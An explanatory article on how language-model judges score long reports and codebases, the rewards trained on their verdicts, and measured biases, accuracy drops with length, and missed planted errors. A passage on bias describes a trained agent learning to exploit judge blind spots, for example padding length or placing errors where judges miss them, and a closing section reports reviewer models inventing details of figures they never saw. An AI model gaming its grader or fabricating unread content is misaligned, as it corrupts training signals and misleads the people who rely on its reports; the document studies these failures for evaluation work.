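# Biases of language-model judges on long documents and codebases

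## What is a language-model judge, and why would anyone train on its verdicts?

A language-model judge is a large language model used to score, compare or criticise a piece of work, usually the output of another language model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text and follow written instructions. Researchers turned to judges because human grading is slow and costly, and because older automatic metrics, which mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, capture little of what makes an essay good.

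Developers now use judges both to evaluate models and to supply the rewards that models learn from. A grading error matters more in training than in a benchmark, because it can change how the next model behaves, not just make a reported score wrong.

### One report, graded several ways

Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can search the web and use other tools over many steps, has to find out whether a city should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. It returns a 25-page report. How good is the report?

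In the simplest method, called pointwise judging, the judge receives the question and the report and returns a score. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) contains a typical prompt, which tells the judge to rate an answer from 1 to 10 on factors such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. The method's weakness is that nothing defines what each score means. Ye, Wang and colleagues point out in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2025) that a judge without a reference answer has trouble scoring objectively and is easily swayed by context.

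A second agent could write another report on the same buses. In pairwise judging, the judge receives both reports and picks the better one, while in listwise judging it ranks a whole set. Neither method requires agreement on what a score of 7 means. But in a pairwise comparison, one report has to come first in the prompt, and the judge has to read 50 pages instead of 25.

A rubric splits the question into a written list of criteria, and the judge rules on each one. For the bus report, an expert or another language model might write four criteria: the report gives the lifetime cost of a bus (weight 3), compares driving range in winter (weight 2), makes a recommendation that follows from its own figures (weight 2), and quotes a subsidy without a source (weight −1, because this is a fault). Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) train a research agent this way in *DR Tulu*. Their judge gives each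 criterion a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is the weighted sum of those marks divided by the sum of the positive weights. A report that fully meets the first and third criteria, half meets the second, and quotes a subsidy without a source scores (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 − 1 × 1) / (3 + 2 + 2) = 5/7, or about 0.71.

A reference is an expert's answer, or other evidence, that the judge can compare the work with. In this example, it might be a transport engineer's own study of the bus fleet. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends references for factual tasks, where the judge may lack reliable knowledge. A judge can also use a rubric and references together. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) receives the question, the report and one criterion at a time, with supporting evidence if the criterion is factual, and gives a mark from 0 to 4.

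The extra material seems to help. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical and science questions under several judging set-ups. Training on rubric-guided scores gave better results than training on bare 1-to-10 scores, by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini both assigned the training rewards and graded HealthBench, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from the trained model learning what that judge scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but easier to trust, because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

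### How long is long?

Developers measure text in tokens, the short strings of characters that software splits a text into before a model processes it. A token is often a word or part of one. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that 100 tokens make about 75 words. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or 400 tokens a page, so the 25-page bus report comes to about 10,000 tokens. That is a realistic size. For *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gathered 640 AI-written research reports that average 10,131 tokens, along with scientific surveys that average nearly 29,000 tokens, or about 70 pages each.

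OpenAI's rule is for English prose, so it gives only order-of-magnitude estimates for code. If a line of code holds 40 characters, it takes about 10 tokens. A 300-line diff (the lines that a code change adds, removes or alters) would then take about 3,000 tokens, and a 100,000-line repository (all the files of a software project) would take about a million.

The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can process at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, released in September 2026, has a window of 1 million tokens, and *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* lists 1,050,000 for OpenAI's model of the same month. Each can write at most 128,000 tokens in a single response. The bus report would fill about one hundredth of a current judge's window, and the 100,000-line repository would fill all of it. An agent that works for weeks can produce more than any window holds, over many responses.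 Single reports now fit, but that does not ensure that a judge uses the window well.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe how it works. A model attempts a task, and an automatic grader scores the attempts. The training algorithm then uses the scores to update the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that successful strategies become more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests or a language model with a rubric.

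Gunjal and colleagues' experiment is a simple example of this loop. The model in training writes 16 answers to each question, the judge scores each one, and an algorithm called GRPO compares the scores within the group. Suppose four attempts at the bus report score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The average is 0.6, so the algorithm makes the last attempt more likely and the first less likely, and leaves the likelihood of the middle two roughly unchanged. If all four had scored 0.6, the model would have learned nothing, as Barber and Denain note. For the same reason, a judge that scores every attempt too high by the same amount does no harm here, because the differences between attempts stay the same.

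A judge may write a page of reasons, but the training algorithm receives only a number, such as 0.7, and applies it to the whole attempt. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a real system much like the bus example. An agent plans, searches, compares sources and drafts a report, and a judge marks the finished text against a rubric. Every earlier step is trained on that single final reward. To assign credit to the steps more sensibly, the developers add a critic, a second network that estimates from each point in the attempt how well the attempt will turn out.

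Cost also affects the choice of judge. Grading each report against a full rubric with a large model would have taken dozens of calls, which was too expensive for the Step-DeepResearch developers at the scale of training. Instead, they had a strong model score sample reports and trained a cheaper judge to imitate it. The cheaper judge was therefore also trained to reproduce any bias in the strong model's scores.

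Such a judge is a reward model, which is trained to give a number or a preference that serves as reward. *JudgeStealer* (2026) contrasts it with a prompted judge, whose criteria are written in its instructions and can change from task to task. A reward model learns its criteria from its training data and usually gives no explanation. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, criticise such bare scores for making it hard to tell why one answer beat another, and the field has begun to move away from them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek has replaced them with rubrics and a reward model that writes its judgments as text. The model being trained also serves as this reward model, so it grades its own work.

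### Why not use a test?

Developers use exact checks where they exist. DeepSeek still relies on rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. Gunjal and colleagues treat such checks as the extreme case of a rubric, one with a single criterion that a program can check.

The bus report has no answer key. A program could confirm that its cost table adds up, but nobody can write a test for whether the recommendation follows from the evidence, or whether the agent failed to consider if the depot's power supply can charge eighty buses overnight. The Step-DeepResearch developers had the same problem even with human graders. Open-ended questions had no single right answer, and checking every fact would have cost so much that they required graders to verify only the key ones. Code is easier to check because it can be tested, but tests don't capture everything. One researcher told Barber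 and Denain that many solutions will pass the same tests, while some make better design choices than others.

Shao and colleagues argue that the skill a model gains from training on short questions with checkable answers does not extend to realistic long-form work. Their agent, which trained on long answers, scored 15.6 points higher on average than the strongest open rival, whose training had centred on short ones. The comparison somewhat favours their agent, because its training and the benchmarks both graded answers against rubrics.

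Human experts could do the grading, but they cost more. Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 for expert annotation of their 640 reports, or $3.50 each. In a training experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The stated batch sizes imply about 12,800 answers, or a tenth of a cent each. Those answers were much shorter than research reports, but even if a long report cost a hundred times as much to judge, an expert would still cost about 35 times as much as the model.

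### Bias and noise

Suppose experts with unlimited time would give the bus report (A) a 7 and its rival (B) a 6. A noisy judge's scores are each off by 2 points, up or down at random. On a single reading, A gets 5 or 9 and B gets 4 or 8, so the worse report wins one time in four, when A gets 5 and B gets 8. Over a hundred readings of each report, the averages will be close to 7 and 6. A biased judge always adds 2 points to B, perhaps because B has more headings. It gives A a 7 and B an 8 on every reading, so averaging doesn't correct the error.

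Noise averages out over repeated judgments, while bias shifts the score in the same direction each time. Training does some of this averaging because it draws on thousands of attempts, so noise mostly makes learning slower and more expensive. Bias is worse if it favors something the model can change. If a judge favors headings, for example, the model can easily add them, and more of the reward may come from headings as training optimizes harder for the judge's score. Consistently overlooking an error is also a bias in this sense, because it always raises the score.

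Some common remedies deal mainly with noise. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models score each training example and the developers keep the median score. This removes stray verdicts and the quirks of any one model, but not a bias that most of the models share. The Step-DeepResearch developers found that judges agreed least, with one another and with human experts, on criteria that a report "partially satisfied". They now count partial success as failure, and a partial fault as a full one, which makes the signal steadier but cruder. Under that rule the bus report loses its half mark for winter range and drops from 5/7 to 4/7.

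Ye and colleagues detect bias by changing something that should not affect the verdict and checking whether the verdict changes. For example, they might have a model lengthen an answer without adding information, then have the judge compare the pair again. Verdicts can also flip by chance, so they rerun the judge on the unchanged pair too. If lengthening the answer flips verdicts more often than rerunning the judge does, the excess is evidence of bias.

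### Long input and long output

A judging task can be long in two ways. If an agent reads a 500-page transport plan and answers a question about it in one paragraph, the judge has to check a short answer against a long source. With the bus report, the judged work is itself long. A model that does well at the first task may not do well at the second. It may reliably find a named fact somewhere in 500 pages and still fail to notice that page 3 of a report contradicts page 19, because it isn't told which two sentences to compare.

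The situations also combine. A reviewer of a ten-line diff judges a short output but may need the whole repository to see what the change breaks. The bus report draws on dozens of web pages, and a judge may or may not see them, depending on its design. The Step-DeepResearch judge was trained on triples of question, rubric and report, without the source documents. A judge with only those inputs cannot catch a figure misquoted from a source unless the rubric happens to contain the right one.

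### Evidence from short answers

Most of what researchers know about judges comes from testing them on much shorter outputs. Chen and colleagues counted the tokens in seven established benchmarks for judges. The average output ranged from 94 tokens in RPR, which tests how judges handle preferences that depend on context, to 446 in JudgeBench, which tests whether they recognise correct answers in areas such as mathematics and code. MT-Bench, from 2023, averages 194. Half of the outputs in LLMBar have 49 tokens or fewer, which is under 40 words. The bus report is more than twenty times as long as the average output in JudgeBench.

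Some findings may well carry over to long documents. A judge that gives higher scores to a confident tone in a paragraph will presumably do so in a chapter. But a false sentence of twenty words makes up more than a quarter of a 70-word answer and less than 0.3% of a 7,500-word report. Some demands, such as consistency between sections or coverage of many subtopics, hardly arise in a paragraph. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, LongJudgeBench, with outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens, to test judges on such work.

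Two questions remain open: whether judges' faults grow with the length of the work, and whether training would reinforce those faults. If accuracy falls only because verdicts become noisier, training on long work needs more verdicts and more money. If judges merely become more lenient towards everything long, comparisons between reports of similar length still hold. The dangerous case is a fault that grows with length and rewards something the agent can produce at will, such as extra pages or errors in places the judge tends to miss. Each round of training would then push the agent to produce a little more of it.

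## Do judges become less accurate as documents get longer?

In LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues gave judges long documents that experts had already graded and counted how often the two agreed. The judges agreed with the experts much less often than one would want from a source of training rewards. Length explains only part of this disagreement, perhaps a small part.

### Expert labels for 1,944 judging tasks

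LongJudgeBench combines six datasets. Two contain research reports by AI agents, much like the bus report. A third contains scientific surveys, with one written by people and three by machines on each topic. The other three contain pairs of creative texts, systematic reviews of clinical studies, and long chains of reasoning whose final answer is either right or wrong.

People provided all the labels. Three experts scored each research report in DeepResearch Bench from 0 to 100 on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well it followed the instructions. For the research reports in RealDeepResearch, two annotators scored logical structure, presentation and bias from 0 to 10, and a third stepped in when their scores were far apart. Doctoral researchers in computer science ranked the surveys, and eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology compared the clinical reviews.

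Chen and colleagues tested seven models as judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. They ran one of the seven, the smaller Qwen3-32B, both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made eight configurations. Each configuration judged the work with no help, with a rubric, with a reference, and with both, for a total of 32 combinations. Mean accuracy was 0.56. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 0.67, and only 12 of the 32 exceeded 0.60.

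A model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it judged. Without help, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.46, behind Qwen3-32B at 0.55. Reasoning did not reliably help. It raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on RealDeepResearch but lowered the model's overall average from 0.58 to 0.53.

### What a score of 0.56 means

Chen and colleagues compare their mean of 0.56 with a baseline of 0.5, the expected score for choosing between two outputs at random. That baseline is right only if there are no ties. A judge that scores reports one at a time can easily give two of them the same mark, and LongJudgeBench counts a verdict as correct only if it matches the experts' preference exactly. If the experts give the bus report 7.1 and the other report 6.8, and the judge gives both a 7, the verdict counts as incorrect.

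Ties can therefore lower the score that a judge would get by guessing. Suppose the experts call a share *t* of pairs ties, and the judge calls a random share *s* of pairs ties and guesses on the rest. The judge is right whenever both call a tie, and in half of the cases where neither does, so its expected accuracy is *ts* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *s*)/2. With no ties, this gives 0.5. If the experts never call a tie and the judge does so on 30% of pairs, it gives 0.35. A judge that called the same share of ties but got three quarters of the remaining pairs right would score about 0.53. That is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing without ties, but well above the 0.35 this judge would get by guessing.

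Without help, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 0.35 on RealDeepResearch, apparently far worse than a coin flip. But the rank correlation between its scores and the experts' was +0.35, on a scale where −1 means the opposite order, 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, so it was ordering the reports in roughly the right direction. Its low accuracy probably comes mostly from ties and cases where the judge gave no valid verdict, both of which Chen and colleagues count as wrong. Other low scores do reflect poor ranking. GPT-5.2 with a rubric scored 0.20 on the content of the surveys, and its rank correlation was −0.34, so it tended to reverse the experts' order.

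A score of 1 is not a realistic ceiling either. The experts behind DeepResearch Bench agreed with one another 68% of the time. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a test in which five experts judged each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed on 58% of verdicts, while a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with an individual expert on 68%. With only ten pairs of reports, the margin of error on the judge's figure runs from 54% to 80%. Still, where experts differ this much, a judge that scores 0.65 against them may be about as good as another expert.

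### Accuracy by length

To isolate the effect of length, Chen and colleagues tested four of the stronger judges (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6) without a rubric or reference. They split each dataset by length into four equal parts and measured accuracy in each part. For pairs of outputs, they used the average length of the two. The table shows the direction of the trend they found in each dataset, along with the four judges' average accuracy on the whole dataset.

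| Work judged | Mean length (tokens) | Mean accuracy of the four judges | From the shortest quarter to the longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific surveys | 28,758 | 0.69 (structure), 0.74 (content) | Falls |
| Research reports, DeepResearch Bench | 18,013 | 0.60 | Peaks in the second quarter |
| Research reports, RealDeepResearch | 10,131 | 0.46 | Falls |
| Systematic reviews | 4,764 | 0.51 | Differs between judges |
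| Creative writing | 3,509 | 0.58 | No fall, and a rise for some judges |
| Chains of reasoning | 3,053 | 0.58 | Falls |

Accuracy falls as documents get longer in three datasets and shows no steady fall in the other three. The three where it falls include the datasets with the longest and the shortest documents. The judges were most accurate on the surveys, which are almost ten times as long as the chains of reasoning.

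The research reports in DeepResearch Bench and RealDeepResearch have almost the same median length, about 9,600 tokens, but judges' accuracy declined steadily with length in one set and not in the other. DeepResearch Bench has a high mean length because of a few very long reports, one of them about 158,000 tokens. But the sets also differ in what the experts graded and in format, since RealDeepResearch keeps the tables, figures and layout of real documents while DeepResearch Bench stores plain text.

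Length is probably also confounded with the difficulty of the comparison within the datasets. On each survey topic, the simplest of the three machine systems wrote about 2,200 tokens on average, while the other three surveys averaged between 23,000 and 47,000. Pairs that include the short survey therefore average less than about 25,000 tokens per survey, and pairs without it average more than 32,000. The shorter half of the comparisons consists largely of pairs that match the short survey with a full-length one, which should be easy to judge, while the longer half compares full-length surveys with each other. Accuracy would probably fall from the shorter half to the longer half even if length had no effect on the judge.

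The chains of reasoning have a similar problem. A long chain often means the question was hard, and a judge without the answer key has to work out the answer itself. Hard questions would then produce both longer chains and more wrong verdicts.

I can't explain RealDeepResearch away like this, and it is the dataset that most resembles what a research agent would hand in.

The decline in accuracy on longer reports is fairly consistent across the four judges. The cause may be length or some other feature that these reports share. Separating the two would take an experiment that varies only a document's length.

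### What references and rubrics add

Reference answers raised mean accuracy from 0.53 to 0.59, more than any other form of help. Almost all of the gain came from the chains of reasoning, where accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.82, because a judge with the correct answer can just check whether the last line matches it instead of following thousands of tokens of argument. Without that dataset, reference answers raised the average only from about 0.52 to 0.54. That smaller gain is more relevant to a document like the bus report, which has no final answer to check.

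Rubrics helped most with research reports. On DeepResearch Bench they raised accuracy from 0.55 to 0.71, close to the 68% agreement among the experts, although the two figures measure slightly different things. On RealDeepResearch accuracy rose less, from 0.42 to 0.48. Rubrics lowered accuracy on other work. Averaged over the eight configurations, it fell from 0.58 to 0.49 on survey content and from 0.52 to 0.48 on the insight of the clinical reviews.

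Chen and colleagues don't establish why a list of criteria would make a judge worse. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a study of judges that mark mathematical proofs from 0 to 7, suggests one mechanism. In several of its cases, a wrong proof closely resembled the right one. Judges with the full marking scheme tended to look for expected elements, such as the name of a theorem, and seldom gave a low mark. Judges without the scheme had to read the proof and assess its merit themselves, and they caught the errors more often. A survey can similarly cover every topic on a checklist and still treat them badly.

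Giving judges both a reference and a rubric worked worse on average than giving them a reference alone, and sometimes much worse on the surveys. Qwen3-Max scored 0.82 on survey structure with a reference and 0.50 with both. Context limits may explain some of these losses. The four surveys on a topic average about 115,000 tokens together, before any reference or rubric, and Chen and colleagues found that such long prompts sometimes overflowed a judge's context window. They counted every overflow as a wrong verdict. A developer would notice overflows, because no verdict comes back, and could discard them from training, but other wrong verdicts look the same as correct ones.

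### Long answers with machine-made labels

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models, including general chatbots used as judges, on outputs averaging about 3,000 tokens. The benchmark covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. Outside mathematics, the model picks the best of four answers, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. In mathematics, it chooses between a correct and an incorrect solution.

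The best model, a small classifier with 3 billion parameters, scored 74.9%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored within half a point of it. Classifiers did well overall but mostly scored near 70% in mathematics, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason in text before it answers, reached 90%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models do markedly worse on long work than on short, but their own table only weakly supports this. It also lists scores on RewardBench 2, which uses the same best-of-four format for most of its items and has answers averaging about 312 tokens. The small classifier scored 74.9% on both benchmarks. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the long answers, and Claude Opus 4 did slightly worse. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it shows no general loss of accuracy between 300 and 3,000 tokens. A separate experiment gives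 better evidence that length has an effect. They planted errors in texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and GPT-4o generally found fewer of them as the texts got longer.

Ties also affect measured accuracy. When general chatbots scored each answer separately instead of choosing among the four, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 73.6% to 40.8% and Claude Opus 4's from 74.4% to 58.9%. The chatbots often gave several answers the same score, and Huang and colleagues count an item as wrong if any worse answer ties with the best one. Reinforcement learning often relies on this kind of separate scoring, and a tie gives the model being trained nothing to learn from.

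Chen and colleagues object that most of the labels come from language models, which risks circularity. For everything except mathematics, GPT-4o wrote the criteria and scored the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the winners, so a judge may do well by sharing those two models' preferences. The objection is fair, but the labels don't simply favour GPT-4o. When GPT-4o judged directly, it picked the labelled winner only 47% to 60% of the time in the four subsets it had helped to label. That is also a reason to doubt the labels, since the same model's choices change so often with the procedure. The mathematics labels are more reliable because they rest on checked answers.

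### When the source is long

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that compare answers to a question about a long source. Its benchmark, Long-RewardBench, has sources of up to 128,000 tokens. The labels came from automatic metrics, which for summaries counted shared wording.

The first results showed a sharp drop in accuracy on longer documents. Tang and colleagues tested four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on two kinds of task. Most did well with sources under 1,000 tokens, and one was nearly perfect at questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens all four scored below 50%, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on one task at 128,000 tokens.

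Guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable verdicts. Tang and colleagues report that long inputs led models to ignore the required output format or to write explanations that contradicted their own verdicts. The collapse therefore reflects both poor judgment and failure to follow instructions.

Even in 2025, not all judges became less accurate as documents got longer. On a wider set of tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58% at 4,000 tokens and 81% at 128,000, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had almost the same scores. The extra length itself presumably didn't make the judges more accurate. The longest items were probably easier or drew on a different mix of tasks. The same confound affects LongJudgeBench, but in the opposite direction.

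Training recovered much of the lost accuracy. Tang and colleagues had a strong model judge answers against only the relevant passages of a source, then put the rest of the text back to make a long training example with a more reliable label. After this training, one 7-billion-parameter model's score at 128,000 tokens, four times the length it was built to read, rose from 0.8% to 74%. Its score on a benchmark of short answers barely changed.

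### The November 2026 retest

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer judges on 243 pairs from the same benchmark. It mainly concerns decision models, which are fast and cheap to run because they return a probability for each option without writing any text. Kev-4B, the smallest in the main comparison, has 4 billion parameters. The table shows percentage accuracy by approximate source length for the 216 pairs that fit within Kev-4B's limit of about 64,000 tokens.

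| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
| Kev-4B | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 |
| Number of pairs | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 |

GPT-5.6's accuracy stayed around 81% as documents got longer. Kev-4B started close to that level but lost almost 20 points by 8,000 tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also became less accurate on longer documents, but declined less steeply than Kev-4B.

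The samples are too small to support much more than that. With nine pairs in the last column, a single verdict moves the score by 11 points, and with 41 pairs a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The drop for Kev-4B at 8,000 tokens is probably real, but the one for Claude Opus 5.5 could be chance.

Two of the larger decision models scored 0% at 64,000 tokens, but only because their context windows hold 32,000 tokens and Subramanian counts rejected inputs as errors. Claude Opus 5.5 got 95% of the short answers in JudgeBench right, compared with 72% in Subramanian's test. Length can't explain most of that gap, because the model scored only 80% with the shortest sources. Labels based on shared wording may explain part of it.

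### Which decline is left

The collapse at 4,000 tokens was a property of the models that Tang and colleagues tested. Strong current judges stay above chance on sources many times longer, and GPT-5.6 shows no measurable loss of accuracy up to at least 32,000 tokens. Small judges still become less accurate as sources get longer, which matters because developers such as those of Step-DeepResearch train on the verdicts of cheaper judges. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that developers can remove much of this weakness from a small judge, but only by deliberately training it to handle long sources.

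The evidence is less reassuring when the work being judged is long, rather than its sources, because newer judges still make many mistakes. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) asked judges whether a recorded session of computer use, typically 121 steps long, had done what the instruction required. Human annotators had recorded sessions for pairs of similar instructions, so swapping the instructions produced convincing failures. On the harder part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5's accuracy, averaged over successes and failures, was 81% when it could use tools to look through the recording and 69% when it received everything in one prompt. A judge that always said yes would score 50%. The open model Qwen 3.6 27B did worse with tools, scoring 70% compared with 78% in one prompt. The way a judge reads long work can therefore matter as much as the choice of judge, although the paper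 doesn't break down these results by length.

The steady fall in accuracy on RealDeepResearch is the best evidence that judges become less accurate as the judged work itself gets longer. It appeared in all four judges tested, on documents as long as those that research agents now produce. But the newest OpenAI model in LongJudgeBench is GPT-5.2. Neither GPT-5.6 nor Claude Opus 5.5 has a published result on the RealDeepResearch reports, so the decline may already be smaller than Chen and colleagues measured.

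## Do judges miss errors buried deep in long documents and agent logs?

Judges miss many of these errors. In the experiments below, they missed between a third and nearly all of the errors that researchers planted in documents, and they seldom identified the mistake that made a long agent run fail. It is less clear that depth causes these misses, because the experiments that varied depth used older models.

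A buried error is a fault in a small part of a long work, either far from the beginning and end or visible only by comparing distant parts. A judge's overall accuracy doesn't measure how often it misses such errors. For example, a judge may pick the better of two reports on buses because that report is clearer, without noticing that the other misstates the price of electricity.

### Planting an error at a known depth

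Researchers plant errors in documents to test judges, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real 25-page report from which to calculate the share a judge found. Suppose they make two copies of the bus report. On page 13 of one copy, they insert a false sentence about how many buses the depot can charge overnight. At the same point in the other, they insert a true sentence of similar length and style. A judge that notices the false sentence will prefer the second copy, and a judge that misses it will be right about half the time.

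The harmless counterpart matters because any inserted sentence can interrupt the flow of the text. Without that counterpart, a judge might prefer the untouched copy just because it reads more smoothly.

The researchers can then move the two sentences from page 13 to page 2 or page 24 without changing the report's length. They can also keep the sentences halfway through and lengthen the report from 5 pages to 25. They can rarely do this with natural documents, because the longer ones also differ in subject and difficulty.

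Huang and colleagues ran this experiment with 100 prompts from their benchmark. For each prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote answers at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers inserted a false fact or a harmful phrase into one answer in each pair and a true or harmless counterpart into the other. They allowed one insertion per 1,000 tokens, or 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 per prompt. With 100 prompts and two kinds of error, that makes 7,200 insertions. The test has the same number of pairs, so each pair probably contains a single error at one depth.

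GPT-4o did worse as the answers grew longer, and it missed more errors in the middle of an answer than at either end. The other judge, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, is a classifier that outputs only a score. Its accuracy held up with length, but it caught errors near the end more often than earlier ones. Huang and colleagues suspect this comes from its training data, in which the two texts of a pair open with the same prompt and differ only later. Training on such pairs does little to teach a model to attend to the beginning.

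They also trained new judges on 30,000 pairs sorted by length. Judges that write their verdicts tended to do better after training on longer texts, while classifiers did about equally well after training on any length. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that training on long sources recovers much of a small judge's lost accuracy.

The planted-error test covers only two judges, and its longest answers are shorter than the bus report. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may not share its weakness in the middle of a text. Subramanian's retest found GPT-5.6 steady on sources of up to 32,000 tokens, which suggests that newer judges handle long text better, but the retest planted no errors and the judged answers were short.

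### Beginning, middle and end of a financial document

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), He, Gu and colleagues planted errors in 973 Chinese financial documents, including research reports, tender notices and contracts. GPT-4o wrote the errors, and 4,123 remained after five financial experts checked them. A judge had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error. This is harder than choosing between two copies of a document, and guessing would score close to zero.

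He and colleagues divided each document into a beginning, a middle and an end. Six of the nine models they compared did worst in the middle. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 22.7% at the beginning, 13.1% in the middle and 20.6% at the end. But GPT-3.5 did best in the middle, and Qwen3-14B did worst at the beginning when it ran without step-by-step reasoning. He and colleagues don't state which metric these percentages use, so the gaps between positions are more informative than the scores. The comparison leaves out GPT-4o, the strongest model in the main test.

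The main test measures recall, the share of real errors that a judge finds, and precision, the share of its reported errors that are real. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. GPT-4o had a recall of 67% and a precision of 38%, so most of the errors it reported were not real. Its recall may be inflated, because GPT-4o had written the errors and screened them before the experts saw them. Two second-year finance students who checked 100 of the documents found fewer errors than GPT-4o did, but more than 80% of those they reported were real.

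The best F1 score of any model fell from 59.7% on industry research reports, which are short, to 9.5% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents. These two kinds of document also differ in ways other than length. Some documents had up to 120,000 words, while most of the open models had a context window of about 32,000 tokens, so part of the drop may come from text that did not fit.

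GPT-5, a newer model, did somewhat better, with 50% recall and 57% precision on a separate set of 56 English documents containing 198 errors. He et al. did not break that result down by position.

### Three reasons for missing an error

A judge may miss an error because its attention is diluted. A language model weighs the tokens of its input against one another, and one false sentence may have less influence among 8,000 tokens than among 1,000. If dilution is the cause, judges should miss more errors in longer texts even when each error is obvious on its own, such as a date of 31 April. GPT-4o's results in the experiment by Huang and colleagues fit this pattern.

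A judge can find other errors, such as a contradiction between page 3 and page 19 of the bus report, only by comparing passages. The number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the text. A report with 50 factual statements has 1,225 pairs to compare, and one with 500 has 124,750.

Finally, a judge may find a plausible fault early in the document and write its verdict without examining the rest. This is a particular risk when the judge uses tools to open parts of a long record, because it decides how much to read. If judges miss errors for this reason, telling them to keep looking should help.

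These causes call for different remedies. For instance, cutting the report into pieces reduces dilution but also separates page 3 from page 19. He et al. tested five configurations of small open models on whole documents and on documents in pieces. The best prompt for whole documents gave an average F1 of 30.6%, and the best for pieces gave 28.9%. The benefit and harm of splitting may have largely cancelled out.

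### Errors that need a comparison

In the financial documents, errors that needed reasoning across the text, such as conflicting dates or figures, were harder to find than errors of general knowledge. GPT-4o's F1 was 38% on reasoning errors and 52% on knowledge errors, and Qwen3-14B's recall was 23% on reasoning errors and 50% on knowledge errors. Distance explains only part of this gap, because the reasoning errors include wrong calculations, which can be hard to spot even within one paragraph.

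Training can reduce this weakness. He et al. trained Qwen3-14B on about 18,000 document fragments, nearly half of which contained planted errors. Its overall F1 rose from 43% to 54%, and its F1 on contradictory dates rose from 46% to 67%.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Most errors contradicted something elsewhere in the paper. For example, one abstract was changed to give a speed-up of 2.5 times, while the results section still gave the original 2.25. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then wrote peer reviews of the manuscripts.

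The reviews caught 12.1% of the errors. The easiest to catch were statistical claims that were invalid as written, such as a "significant" result with p = 0.08. When the models worked from text alone, Pixtral caught 67% of these and Qwen 28%. Pixtral caught 36% of the altered numbers and Qwen only 1%. Neither model caught a reversed trend, such as a sentence claiming that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. The models did better on claims that can be checked within one sentence than on claims that must be checked against a table, which suggests that the need for comparison is one cause of the missed errors.

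Alharbi then added an instruction to check the abstract's numbers against the tables and the claims about figures against the images. Detection rose to 22.2%, so the models had missed some errors only because they had not been asked to check, but they still missed most errors even when told what to compare.

Pixtral proposed the errors, reviewed the manuscripts and scored which errors the reviews had caught, so its lead over Qwen may be inflated. Alharbi rechecked 63 of Pixtral's scoring decisions and agreed with 92%. Both reviewers are older models, and the experiment did not vary the depth of the errors or the length of the manuscripts.

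### Judges that report errors that aren't there

When the models Alharbi tested received manuscripts without figures, half of their reviews described the figures anyway. A judge may not indicate that it hasn't read something, and may invent details about it instead.

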